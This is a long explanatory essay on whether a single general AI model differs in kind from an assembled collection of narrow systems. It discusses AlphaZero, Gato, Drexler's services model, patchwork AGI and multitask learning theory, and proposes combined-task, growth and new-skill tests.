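# Is one AI model that is superhuman at several tasks different in kind from a collection of narrow systems?

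## What is being compared, and what a difference in kind would mean

A narrow system is a program built for one task, such as playing chess, or for a few closely related tasks. A general model is a single trained network that performs many unrelated tasks. Some narrow systems have been superhuman for decades, meaning they do better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions. General models are newer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they now perform at or above the level of human experts on standardised tests in a growing range of subjects. People disagree about whether a general model that surpasses the best humans at several tasks differs in kind from a collection of narrow systems. Some hold that skills inside one network share internal machinery, help each other during training and combine in ways that separate systems cannot. Others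 hold that a general model's breadth is the sum of its specialised skills, and that engineers can join separate systems whenever a task requires it.

A narrow system can outperform people at one task and be unable to do others. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but cannot work out which sum a word problem calls for. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), but it could only play chess. Even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself and beat a leading program at each, but the network that had learned one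 game could not play the others. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids but cannot discuss what the protein does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts its predictions as more accurate than those of the most capable scientists.

### Weights, training and prompts

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the general models are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers that represent a board, an image or a text, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. The weights are the adjustable values in that arithmetic, and there are often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly over many examples to bring the output closer to the target. The values that the middle layers compute for an input are called activations, and they form the network's representation of that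 input. In a chess network, some pattern of activations may appear when a king is exposed, although no programmer programmed it in. A shared representation is one that the network uses for more than one task.

Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data, in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the same weights on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score instead of being shown the right answer, and its weights shift towards the actions that scored well. AlphaZero began with random weights, and its score was the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). A prompt is what the user gives the finished model, such as an instruction or a few worked examples, and it changes the output but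 not the weights. Training on one task may improve a network at another, which is called transfer, or make it worse, which is called interference or negative transfer.

### From separate programs to one network

AlphaZero, often discussed as an early general system, had a general learning algorithm. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm and network design, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate instance for each game. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and rates 4,672 conceivable moves. The Go network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and rates 362. Even leaving strategy aside, the weights for one of these games therefore do not fit the other's input. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) accordingly says that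 AlphaZero does not do "strict transfer learning".

Later experimenters avoided the mismatch by using networks that accept boards of different sizes. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), weights trained on one board game sometimes worked well in another with no further training, especially when they were moved from a smaller game to a larger one. In other pairs of games, the transferred weights clearly hurt performance, even after fine-tuning.

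Gato, which DeepMind presented in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), instead used one set of weights for every task. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into one kind of token sequence and trained a network of 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks. A prompt, usually a recorded demonstration, indicated the task. Gato scored above half of the expert's mark on more than 450 tasks and matched or passed the average human at 23 Atari video games. These results do not make it superhuman in the sense used here, since the average human is a low standard. A network of the same size trained only on Atari games passed the average human at 44. This shows that putting many skills into one network can reduce its performance on some of them, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the Atari network could use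 all its capacity and training on one domain.

These cases belong to a range:

| Arrangement | Example | What the skills have in common | What passes between them in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | A calculator, Deep Blue and AlphaFold | Nothing | Nothing, unless a person carries it |
| One algorithm, trained separately for each task | AlphaZero | The learning procedure and the network design | Nothing |
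| One network trained on many tasks | Gato | Nearly all the weights | Activations, where training has made use of them |
| One network with internal routing | A mixture-of-experts model | Some of the weights | Activations |
| A general model that calls narrow tools | A language model with a calculator and a chess engine | Weights within the model, none with the tools | Text, numbers or files |

Routing means sending each input to the component or part of a network best suited to it. A mixture-of-experts model does this internally, using a learned router to pick a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of input. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, regard such a model as specialised on the inside.

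"One model" and "collection" are therefore two ends of a range. MultiModel, a 2017 network that Reed and colleagues list among Gato's forerunners, falls in between. It had separate input stages for text, images, audio and categories, but shared the rest of its weights across eight tasks. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that tasks share representations. When Reed and colleagues plotted activations from halfway through Gato for eleven tasks, each task formed its own cluster, with tasks from the same domain close together. This evidence is only suggestive, because their plotting method tends to exaggerate such separation, but a single network could in principle keep its skills nearly as separate as they would be in different programs.

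The usual definitions of generality do not help much here, because they count tasks. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, grades progress towards artificial general intelligence by depth (how well a system does compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the standard example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which rates as superhuman at Go and less than competent at everything else. Other writers have made the breadth scale finer. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that has five levels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break anywhere on the scale. But on any of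 these scales, a large enough collection of narrow programs would score as broad if it had a good way of routing each task to the right program. The only part of Morris and colleagues' scheme that counts against this is the requirement that a general system can also learn new skills.

### A chess move explained in Hindi

Suppose a learner wants to know why a strong player would move a knight to the square f7, and wants the answer in Hindi. She has a chess engine like AlphaZero and a translation system.

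The engine's network computes

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ the weights, **p** a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v a single number between −1 and +1, the expected result of the game. A search then plays out continuations, guided by **p** and v, and the engine chooses the move that the search visited most often. In the matches that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, which makes nearly five million positions behind a single decision. What comes out at the end is "knight to f7" and a value, say 0.64. Training never demanded more than that, since it adjusts the weights to reduce

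l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and **π** is the search's probability distribution over moves. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from **π**, and the third penalises large weights. No term rewards producing reasons that a person could read.

An explanation of the move has to give reasons for it. On f7 the knight attacks the queen and a rook at once, and if the king captures the knight, the king is exposed. The quieter move that the learner had in mind gives Black time to castle. A good teacher would also know whether the learner has met the word "fork". The translation system takes a sentence in one language and returns a sentence in another, so it can correctly translate the engine's output, "knight to f7, 0.64", into Hindi. It could also translate an English explanation, though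 it might mistranslate "bishop", which Hindi-speaking players call a camel, but neither program has written an explanation. The failed capture and the rejected alternative do exist inside the engine, as branches of the search and in some form as activations, but they are lost at the interface, which is whatever one component passes to another.

Engineers can have the engine pass more information to the language model, such as its best few lines of play with a value for each, which the language model can use to write the lesson. The lines show the consequences of the move, but the language model still has to supply the idea behind it, and may supply a wrong one. Engineers could go further by passing the engine's activations to the language model and training both together, which would make it hard to say that there are still two systems.

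A general model that plays chess and writes Hindi does not need such a handover. Explaining its move in Hindi requires composition, which means solving a task by using two or more separately learned skills together. More exactly, this is in-context composition, because the model combines the skills while answering, using the prompt and its own working, without any change to its weights. This is convenient, but the model may choose a worse move than the engine would, and its fluent explanation may have played no part in the choice.

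### The fair rival and three tests

In the strict sense, a collection is a set of narrow systems that exchange nothing. By definition, it fails at every task that needs two of its skills at once. Even a mediocre general model would beat it at teaching chess in Hindi, but that would not make the model new in any interesting way. People don't use narrow systems in isolation either. A chess coach, for example, reads an engine's lines and explains them to a student. The fair comparison is with an assembled system, in which an interface joins narrow systems or models, and a rule or another model decides which one acts. Advocates of specialisation have something like this in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues want the strongest available specialists and, where a task needs several, a system "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed".

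A comparison with an assembled system has to state how good the specialists are, what information the interface carries, and what coordinates them. If the coordinator is a general language model, as in the chess lesson above, and the assembled system performs as well as the single model, the result is evidence that combining components works well. It does not show that narrow components are enough, because the coordinator is not narrow.

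The arrangements in the table form a continuum, so a difference in kind has to show in what the systems can do or learn, not in which side of a dividing line they fall on. There are three tests for such a difference.

The one model passes the **combined-task test** if it does tasks that need several skills and that an assembled system with a stated interface cannot do. A pass applies only to that interface, since a model might beat a system whose parts exchange text but lose to one whose parts exchange activations. A pass is also provisional, because an experiment can show that a particular assembled system failed but can hardly show that no better one is possible. A tie is firmer evidence because it shows that an assembled system can match the model, at least on the tasks tried.

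The **growth test** measures whether the one model's advantage over the specialists grows with the number of skills a task needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each specialist succeeds at its own part 90% of the time and each handover preserves what the next component needs 90% of the time, all independently. The assembled system then completes a task of k skills with probability 0.9^k × 0.9^(k−1). Suppose the one model succeeds at each skill only 85% of the time but loses nothing between skills, so its probability of success is 0.85^k. The specialists lead by 90% to 85% on one skill and are barely ahead on two, but they trail by 59% to 61% on three and by 14% to 20% on ten. For still longer tasks, the ratio of the success rates is a better measure than the gap in percentage points, which shrinks as both rates approach zero. The one model's advantage in this example comes entirely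 from the specialists' imperfect handovers. With perfect handovers, the specialists would win at every length, so passing the growth test is evidence of a difference in kind only if the advantage remains when the interface between specialists is improved.

The **new-skill test** is whether the one model can learn an untrained skill with fewer resources than it would take to build a new narrow system for it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists, but they also take the speed of learning new tasks as the right measure of an intelligent system, so both camps accept much the same test. Early results from Gato were mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining on everything worked best on two tasks without images. On a navigation task, pretraining on similar environments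 alone was enough. On the Atari boxing game, a network with random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Gato was also tested on a real robot arm that had only stacked red blocks on blue and now had to stack blue on green. With 500 human demonstrations, which took under three hours of work, and some simulated ones, the fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

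That comparison leaves out the cost of pretraining, and Gato's pretraining data included about 63 million recorded episodes of control tasks. Suppose pretraining costs P, and adding a skill costs a with the general model and b with a new narrow system, where a is less than b. The general model becomes cheaper once it has gained more than P/(b − a) new skills. Pretraining it for a single robot task would be far too expensive to justify. The value of b should also be based on the best narrow system that engineers could build for the task, which may cost far less than training a network from scratch on 500 demonstrations until it works.

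## Arguments from the concept of intelligence and from human expertise

Many arguments about general models start from a view of what intelligence is, or from facts about human experts, and they tend to mix up three questions: what counts as intelligence, what performs best at a task, and which arrangements of skills can do a task that needs several of them. The first is partly a choice of words, while the other two call for measurement. An answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a collection containing the best chess engine, the best translator and the best system for each other task would beat every rival at each single task. But it would not be intelligent under some definitions, and it could not teach chess in Hindi, which requires combining skills.

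### A mathematician and a set of calculators

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a conceptual case for a difference in kind. They distinguish capability, which is success at tasks, from intelligence, which is the use of a few compressed ideas to solve many different problems. They call such an idea a coarse-graining, a description that drops most of the detail and still predicts what will happen. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can use bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows without tracking individual molecules.

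Their main example is the inverse-square law. The gravitational pull between two bodies, the electric force between two charges and the intensity of a sound all vary with distance r as 1/r², so doubling the distance reduces each to a quarter. Sound follows this law because its energy spreads over a sphere whose area is 4πr². Three calculators, each built for one of these formulas, would together give the right numbers for all three, but they would be no help with the brightness of a small lamp, which would need a fourth. A person who understands why sound fades only needs to notice that light spreads in the same way.

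The argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence consists in reusing a few ideas across many problems, by analogy and with small changes.
2. No number of calculators working side by side does this.
3. A gifted mathematician does, often while being rather poor at calculation.
4. A gifted mathematician therefore differs in kind from a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators".

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is a definition, which a critic can reject. Still, the lamp example shows that the definition picks out something observable. The person learns the new skill with far less effort than an engineer would need to build the new calculator, and the new-skill test measures this difference. But the argument compares two ways of organising skills, not one network with several programs. It applies to a general model only if the model reuses ideas, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that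 language models do. They think developers have trained very large networks towards one benchmark after another, which has probably produced a great deal of capability. If so, one set of weights may hold many separate tricks.

To change the minds of Krakauer and colleagues, investigators would have to find compressed ideas inside a network, and show that the network uses them and that they make further problems easier. Higher scores would not be enough, even if they rose suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy at three-digit addition rose from 8% in a model with 13 billion weights to 80% in one with 175 billion. A long program's accuracy can jump in the same way when its last missing part is added, without any new idea. One candidate for the stronger evidence is OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and formed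 an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case incomplete, because other researchers have described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe how quickly a person can take up an idea. In experiments they report, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, they gradually developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People who received a verbal explanation developed the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model. An experimenter could look for it by comparing a model's activations after a sentence of instruction with its activations after long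 training on examples.

One of their remarks about teaching supports the opposing view. People teach mathematics with a few words and figures, without copying the connections in a brain, so a narrow interface can carry a powerful idea, provided the receiver already knows enough to use it. The inverse-square law, for example, spread easily among physicists, who are separate systems joined by text. A wider channel would not help the chess engine and the translation program, because neither can produce an explanation.

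### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking. He argues that human experts work mainly from large stores of patterns that apply in one domain and fail outside it, yet we count them as intelligent. A system of millions of specialised modules would work in much the same way, so he argues that consistency requires us to count it as intelligent too, even if its modules had no ideas in common. He calls such a system an archipelago of experts.

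The argument depends mainly on the claim about people, which Kilov supports with experiments. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, participants read about a general attacking a fortress surrounded by mined roads. A large force would have set off the mines, so he sent small groups down every road at once. Participants then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, which presented the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found this solution, and perhaps only one of them had recognised the analogy. In another, 35–43% found it. When the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

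The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval around 3 out of 15 people runs from about 4% to 48%. Kilov also gives no figure for people who read no story at all, so we can't tell how much an unprompted story helps. The gap between the groups with and without a hint is more informative. Many of the people who failed probably remembered the story and could have used it if somebody had pointed to it, as the people given a hint did. They didn't connect the problem to the relevant knowledge, which is what routing does in an assembled system.

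Applying the knowledge can be hard too. In a 1991 study, Novick and Holyoak taught college students to solve a problem about planting a garden by finding a least common multiple. The students then tried problems about arranging a band and packing cookies that could be solved the same way. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when the experimenters had told them which numbers in the problems corresponded.

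Experts do better inside their fields, but those fields can be very small. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than weaker players do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. In another study, masters solved four puzzles with the same motif, then used it again on a fifth and overlooked a better solution that less experienced players found. Radiologists were no quicker than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. Among surgeons, earlier use of a virtual-reality simulator predicted scores on it, but years of practice and the number of keyhole operations did not.

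The chess result is stronger evidence than the surgical result because the experimenters kept the same board and pieces and changed only the arrangement. Kilov cites another study in which surgical simulator scores predicted performance on patients poorly, so the simulator may be a bad measure of surgery. If so, the fact that its scores did not reflect surgeons' experience shows little about how narrow their skill is.

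Kilov also uses a match from 1998 to show that the skills that make up expertise can be separated. Kasparov had beaten an opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess. A month later, the two men drew 3–3 when each played with a computer that calculated tactics for him. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance rested mainly on pattern recognition and rapid calculation. One short match cannot establish that, but it does show that a narrow system can supply part of an expert's skill. In each team, however, a human decided when to trust the machine.

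Most of the studies measure transfer (whether learning one skill improves another) and not composition (whether skills can be used together). A chess teacher's Hindi may have contributed nothing to her chess, but she can still explain a knight move in Hindi. Her skills may be as separate in origin as Kilov supposes and still work together. He describes the modules of his archipelago as isolated islands joined only by "tenuous bridges", and he does not specify what would pass between them. The archipelago might count as intelligent and still be unable to combine skills as the teacher does.

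His comparison also leaves out how people acquire expertise. The same person could have become a surgeon or a bridge player with some years of practice. An artificial archipelago would match people in this respect only if it could build new modules.

The two sides hardly disagree about language models. Both describe current ones as large stores of specialised capability. Kilov would call a large enough store intelligent and Krakauer and colleagues would not, and no experiment could decide between them. They do disagree about how far human expertise rests on general principles, which is a factual question. Even this disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law and similar unifications are real cases of transfer between domains, though he claims such cases are rare.

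He suggests that a scientist who finds several of them may just be lucky. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he writes, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, because the chance is 21,700 in 1,048,576, or 2.1%. The correction supports his point by making lucky runs more common, but coin tosses involve no skill, so the example cannot show that scientists succeed without it. He also cites better evidence, the finding that a scientist's most influential paper falls at random within the sequence of that scientist's papers. This fits a process in which people produce many ideas with little foresight and keep the good ones. It does not show where the ideas come from, and many might still begin as analogies between fields.

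### General, universal and adaptable

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the term "general intelligence". LeCun, a Turing Prize winner then leaving Meta, claimed on a podcast that there is no such thing, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

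Hassabis based his reply on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they can learn anything computable. He accepted that every finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, consider these limits decisive. With finite memory, time and attention, they argue, people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

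The Turing argument has another weakness when used to compare one model with many systems. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer in the same idealised sense, and so is a laptop that stores a thousand narrow programs and a procedure for training more. If universality in principle were enough for generality, an assembled system would be general too.

The two men also drew opposite lessons from chess. LeCun pointed out that people play it badly because they lack the memory to search through many continuations. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a better argument than the one from Turing machines because it concerns abilities that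 arose in one setting and proved useful in another. It supports the view that each human brain has a broad capacity to learn. But many specialists designed the 747 together, by exchanging drawings and specifications, so the aircraft is also an example of what an assembled system can achieve.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks for which they evolved, but they object to calling that range general. Experiments can show how wide the range is and how quickly a person or a machine can learn a task near its edge.

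Distinguishing learning from doing removes some of the confusion. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system must be able to do tasks from the start or be able to learn them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had earlier observed that people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for his competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two, since a released model can keep the same weights however much people use it. A large collection of narrow systems with good routing could satisfy a definition based on doing, but it would also need a part that learns to satisfy one based on learning. The dispute is then about where that part should be.

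### Specialists on a fixed budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. They assume that training resources are finite, that effort spent on one task is unavailable for others, and that users will choose whichever system does best at the task at hand. They draw on biology, where an organism suited to many environments is seldom the best in any one of them, and on economics, where firms that perform too poorly disappear. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. In the limit, a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry to perform worse at each task than a specialist.

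The second premise holds only in part, because some of what a network learns for one task may be useful for another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a training budget E for ten tasks, and that a share s = 0.5 of what a general model learns serves all ten, while the rest serves one task each. Each task then receives

sE + (1 − s)E/10 = 0.55E

of useful training. Ten separate systems that divide the same budget receive 0.1E each, and a single specialist that takes the whole budget receives E. The general model loses to the lone specialist and beats the collection. Real training does not add up so neatly, and interference between tasks could lower the first figure. The example does show that "specialists perform best" can be true of each specialist with a full budget and false of a collection that has to share one.

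Goldfeder and colleagues concede most of what the example assumes. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They hold that a system meant to specialise in many things needs generic knowledge, and they recommend acquiring it by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of unlabelled data. Language models are pretrained this way. They also expect a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave, to let a system plan and take on tasks it has not been trained for. Their proposal is closer to a broad base from which specialists develop quickly than to a set of programs that have nothing in common, though they would still build it from several models of different designs.

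Their argument is hard to refute because it includes an exception. They write that the AI that folds proteins and laundry will fall short unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing inputs to dedicated sub-networks. If a general model did match the protein specialist, they could reply that it must have specialised internally. The claim becomes testable if they state beforehand what would count as internal specialisation. An experimenter might then disable the parts of the network that matter most for laundry and check whether the model's protein predictions stay accurate. If the model lost both abilities, it would have matched the specialist while relying on the same parts of the network for both tasks, which their argument rules out.

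Evolution evidently does not always favour the organism with the narrowest skill, which is a problem for the biological premise. People are the most successful example of learning cited in this debate, and Goldfeder and colleagues attribute human success to quick adaptation across a wide range of tasks.

### Services in place of a single model

Drexler accepted the goal of general intelligence but denied that it requires a single general system. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, different systems translate, recognise images, design aircraft or prove theorems. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. He took general intelligence to be the ability to develop new capabilities without a fixed limit. Because developing a capability is itself a task that a set of services can perform, he argued that a sufficiently broad and well-coordinated set would be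 generally intelligent without a general agent at its centre.

He also described how such a system might choose among its parts. A network can represent both a task and each available service as a vector, a list of numbers, and training can place tasks close to the services that suit them. If **t** is the vector for a task and **s**ᵢ the vector for service i, the system picks the service with the highest value of

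cos(**t**, **s**ᵢ) = **t** · **s**ᵢ / (‖**t**‖ ‖**s**ᵢ‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Drexler pictured the services as tiles on a floor, with each tile covering a region of similar tasks. If a task fell into a gap, a slower service would train a new system to fill it, and the first user would bear the delay and the cost.

A single lookup of this kind finds one service for one task. The request for a chess lesson in Hindi lies near both the chess engine and the translator, but neither can fulfil it. Drexler proposes that higher-level services would divide such a request and delegate the parts. A service that can do this well has to know a good deal about chess, teaching and the learner, so it is not narrow. Drexler also did not think that every component should be narrow. He describes translation as a bounded task that could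 benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so a system that performs one task can still have broad knowledge. His model therefore does not show that narrow knowledge adds up to general ability. It is mainly an argument against assuming that general ability needs one unified agent with its own goals, and a thousand copies of a single network, each working on a bounded task, would fit the model.

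Drexler used human organisations to argue that broad ability comes from division of labour. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and he saw little benefit in merging their daily work. One of his reasons is that people learn slowly and have only one lifetime. This applies less to machines, because a network can train on the experience of many systems and an engineer can copy the result as a file. His other reason, that chemistry and finance require largely different information, does apply to machines, and it implies that a single model would gain little on tasks that are separate. It does not imply this for tasks that combine fields, such as deciding whether a cheaper solvent is worth the redesign of a plant.

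The cost of training is a more serious problem for Drexler's model if developers build each service from scratch. Pretraining one general model and fine-tuning it for each service is cheaper when there are enough services, and a comprehensive set would need a great many. Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, before this approach became common, although he suggested that developers could fine-tune an existing service for a similar task.

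Later general models have also undercut his view that single systems would struggle to become broad. He found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full scope of human knowledge, but one language model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Companies' use of such models looks more like his forecast, since they fine-tune or prompt a general model for a focused role and connect it to tools and other models.

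Neither side's slogan describes a hundred fine-tuned copies of one model. Their skills all come from the same pretraining, but while they work, the copies share no activations and exchange information only through an interface. If each copy needed little fine-tuning, that is evidence for general pretraining under the new-skill test. It doesn't show whether the copies could do together what the original model does alone.

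### Patchworks of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) updates the services model to include AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out a series of actions. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools for it, and would break up tasks that none could manage. Standard protocols for finding tools and exchanging messages would let agents from different developers work together. A better coordinating program might even produce general ability suddenly, without any single agent improving.

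Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that they say no single agent in a group could have produced alone. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then assembles the report.

Some members may lack only a tool. If the fourth agent can run code and the second can search, a single agent with both tools and enough time might write the whole report. The group's success would then show the value of tools and parallel work, but would be weak evidence that the members have separate skills. The same applies to the criterion Tomašev and colleagues propose for recognising a patchwork AGI, which is that a network routinely solves tasks no individual member can solve, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains.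 For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to give the best member all of the group's tools and as much computing as the group used.

Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and engineers build routers to choose among them. That gives companies a reason to use many specialised models even if one general model could do all the work. The argument is compatible with either view about whether the systems being combined can be narrow or must be general. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for agents that are copies of a single base model. A network of such copies would show how much a general model gains from organisation, but it could not show that narrow systems are enough.

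### Predictions that differ

Several of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions, because people who hold different positions would expect different results from the same experiment.

| Claim | Result to expect if it is right | Result to expect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language models hold a bundle of separate capabilities (Krakauer and colleagues, Kilov) | Performance falls steadily as problems look less like the training examples | Performance holds when a problem changes its surface and keeps its structure |
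| A specialist will beat a general model at its own task (Goldfeder and colleagues) | The specialist leads when both systems have the same training budget | The general model ties or leads, with machinery that its other tasks also use |
| Services can provide everything that a single general agent can (Drexler) | Separate services match one general model on tasks that need several skills | The general model stays ahead even after engineers improve the interface |
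| A network of agents can have abilities that its members lack (Tomašev and colleagues) | The network beats its best member when that member has the same tools and computing | The member catches up |

The comparison in the first row is the hardest to carry out on a large language model. An experimenter has to know which examples the model has already seen, and as Krakauer and colleagues point out, outsiders typically do not know what a model's training data contained. A model may solve a problem that looks new because the data included a near copy. Small models trained on data the experimenter has chosen avoid this difficulty, but they are less like the systems that people argue about.

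The argument most relevant to the growth test is an objection to language models that Goldfeder and colleagues take from LeCun. If a model writes one token at a time, and each token has an independent probability e of an error from which the answer cannot recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is about 37% when e is 0.001 and n is 1,000. By this reasoning, a general model should do worse as tasks grow longer and require more skills. The calculation assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake, but a model that checks its own work may do so. An assembled system whose components write text faces the same risk within each component, and can also lose information whenever one component passes work to another. The formula therefore can't show which arrangement is better without measurements of how often each makes errors and how often it recovers.

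## What learning theory says about shared and separate learning

Learning theory is the mathematics of how many examples a system needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. Some of its theorems support learning many tasks together, and others support learning them separately. They rarely contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about how the tasks are related, how large the network is and how much data is available.

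### Why every theorem needs an assumption about tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues based part of their case for specialists on the No Free Lunch theorem. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem as follows: no learning algorithm beats any other on average unless one assumes something about the data. Suppose there are three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of the first two. The third label could still be either 0 or 1, and if every combination of labels is equally likely, any guess about it is right half the time.

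That average covers every conceivable task, and nearly all conceivable tasks are random noise that nobody would want a machine to learn. A chess specialist, a general model and guessing by coin flip all score the same on it, so the theorem gives specialists no advantage. The theorem also applies to a set of specialists with a router, because together they are one procedure for turning data into predictions. It rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable task, but one learner could still be best at every task people care about. Liao and colleagues point out that real tasks obey physical and semantic constraints. Anyone trying to prove that one arrangement learns better than another has to state what those constraints are.

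### Learning many tasks together

Theories of shared learning usually assume that different tasks need the same features of the input. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, assumed an "environment" of related tasks and showed that a learner can do much better by sampling many of them than by studying one. In this approach, the predictor for task t is written f_t ∘ h. The representation h, which all tasks share, turns an input into features, and the function f_t turns those features into an answer for task t. With photographs, h might find edges and textures, while one f recognises cats and another recognises tumours.

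Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, and Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved bounds on the error of such a learner. Without constants and minor terms, the bounds have the form

error ≈ √(C(H)/(nT)) + √(C(F)/n)

Here T is the number of tasks and n is the number of examples for each. H is the set of representations the learner can choose from, F is the set of task-specific functions, and C measures how complex each set is, which is roughly how many adjustable quantities the learner must estimate from the data. "Error" means the extra error compared with the best choice of h and f in those sets. The first term is the part of this error that comes from learning the representation, and all nT examples help reduce it. The second is the part that comes from learning one task's own function,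 and only that task's n examples help reduce it.

Suppose C(H) = 10,000, C(F) = 100 and n = 1,000:

| Tasks learned together | Representation term | Task-specific term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The formula omits constants, so the figures are useful for comparison but are not error rates. Going from one task to 1,000 cuts the bound to about an eighth. To reach a bound of 0.42, a learner would need about 70,000 examples if it learned one task alone, but only 1,000 examples per task if it learned 1,000 tasks together. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred tasks. After that, the task-specific term dominates, and only more examples of the task itself can reduce it.

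*Learning Model Bias* (2019), a reissue of a paper from the 1990s, shows that in suitable environments, learning T tasks together takes at most about a + b/T examples per task, up to a constant. If a = 100 and b = 10,000, this bound is 10,100 examples for a task learned alone and 110 for each of 1,000 tasks learned together.

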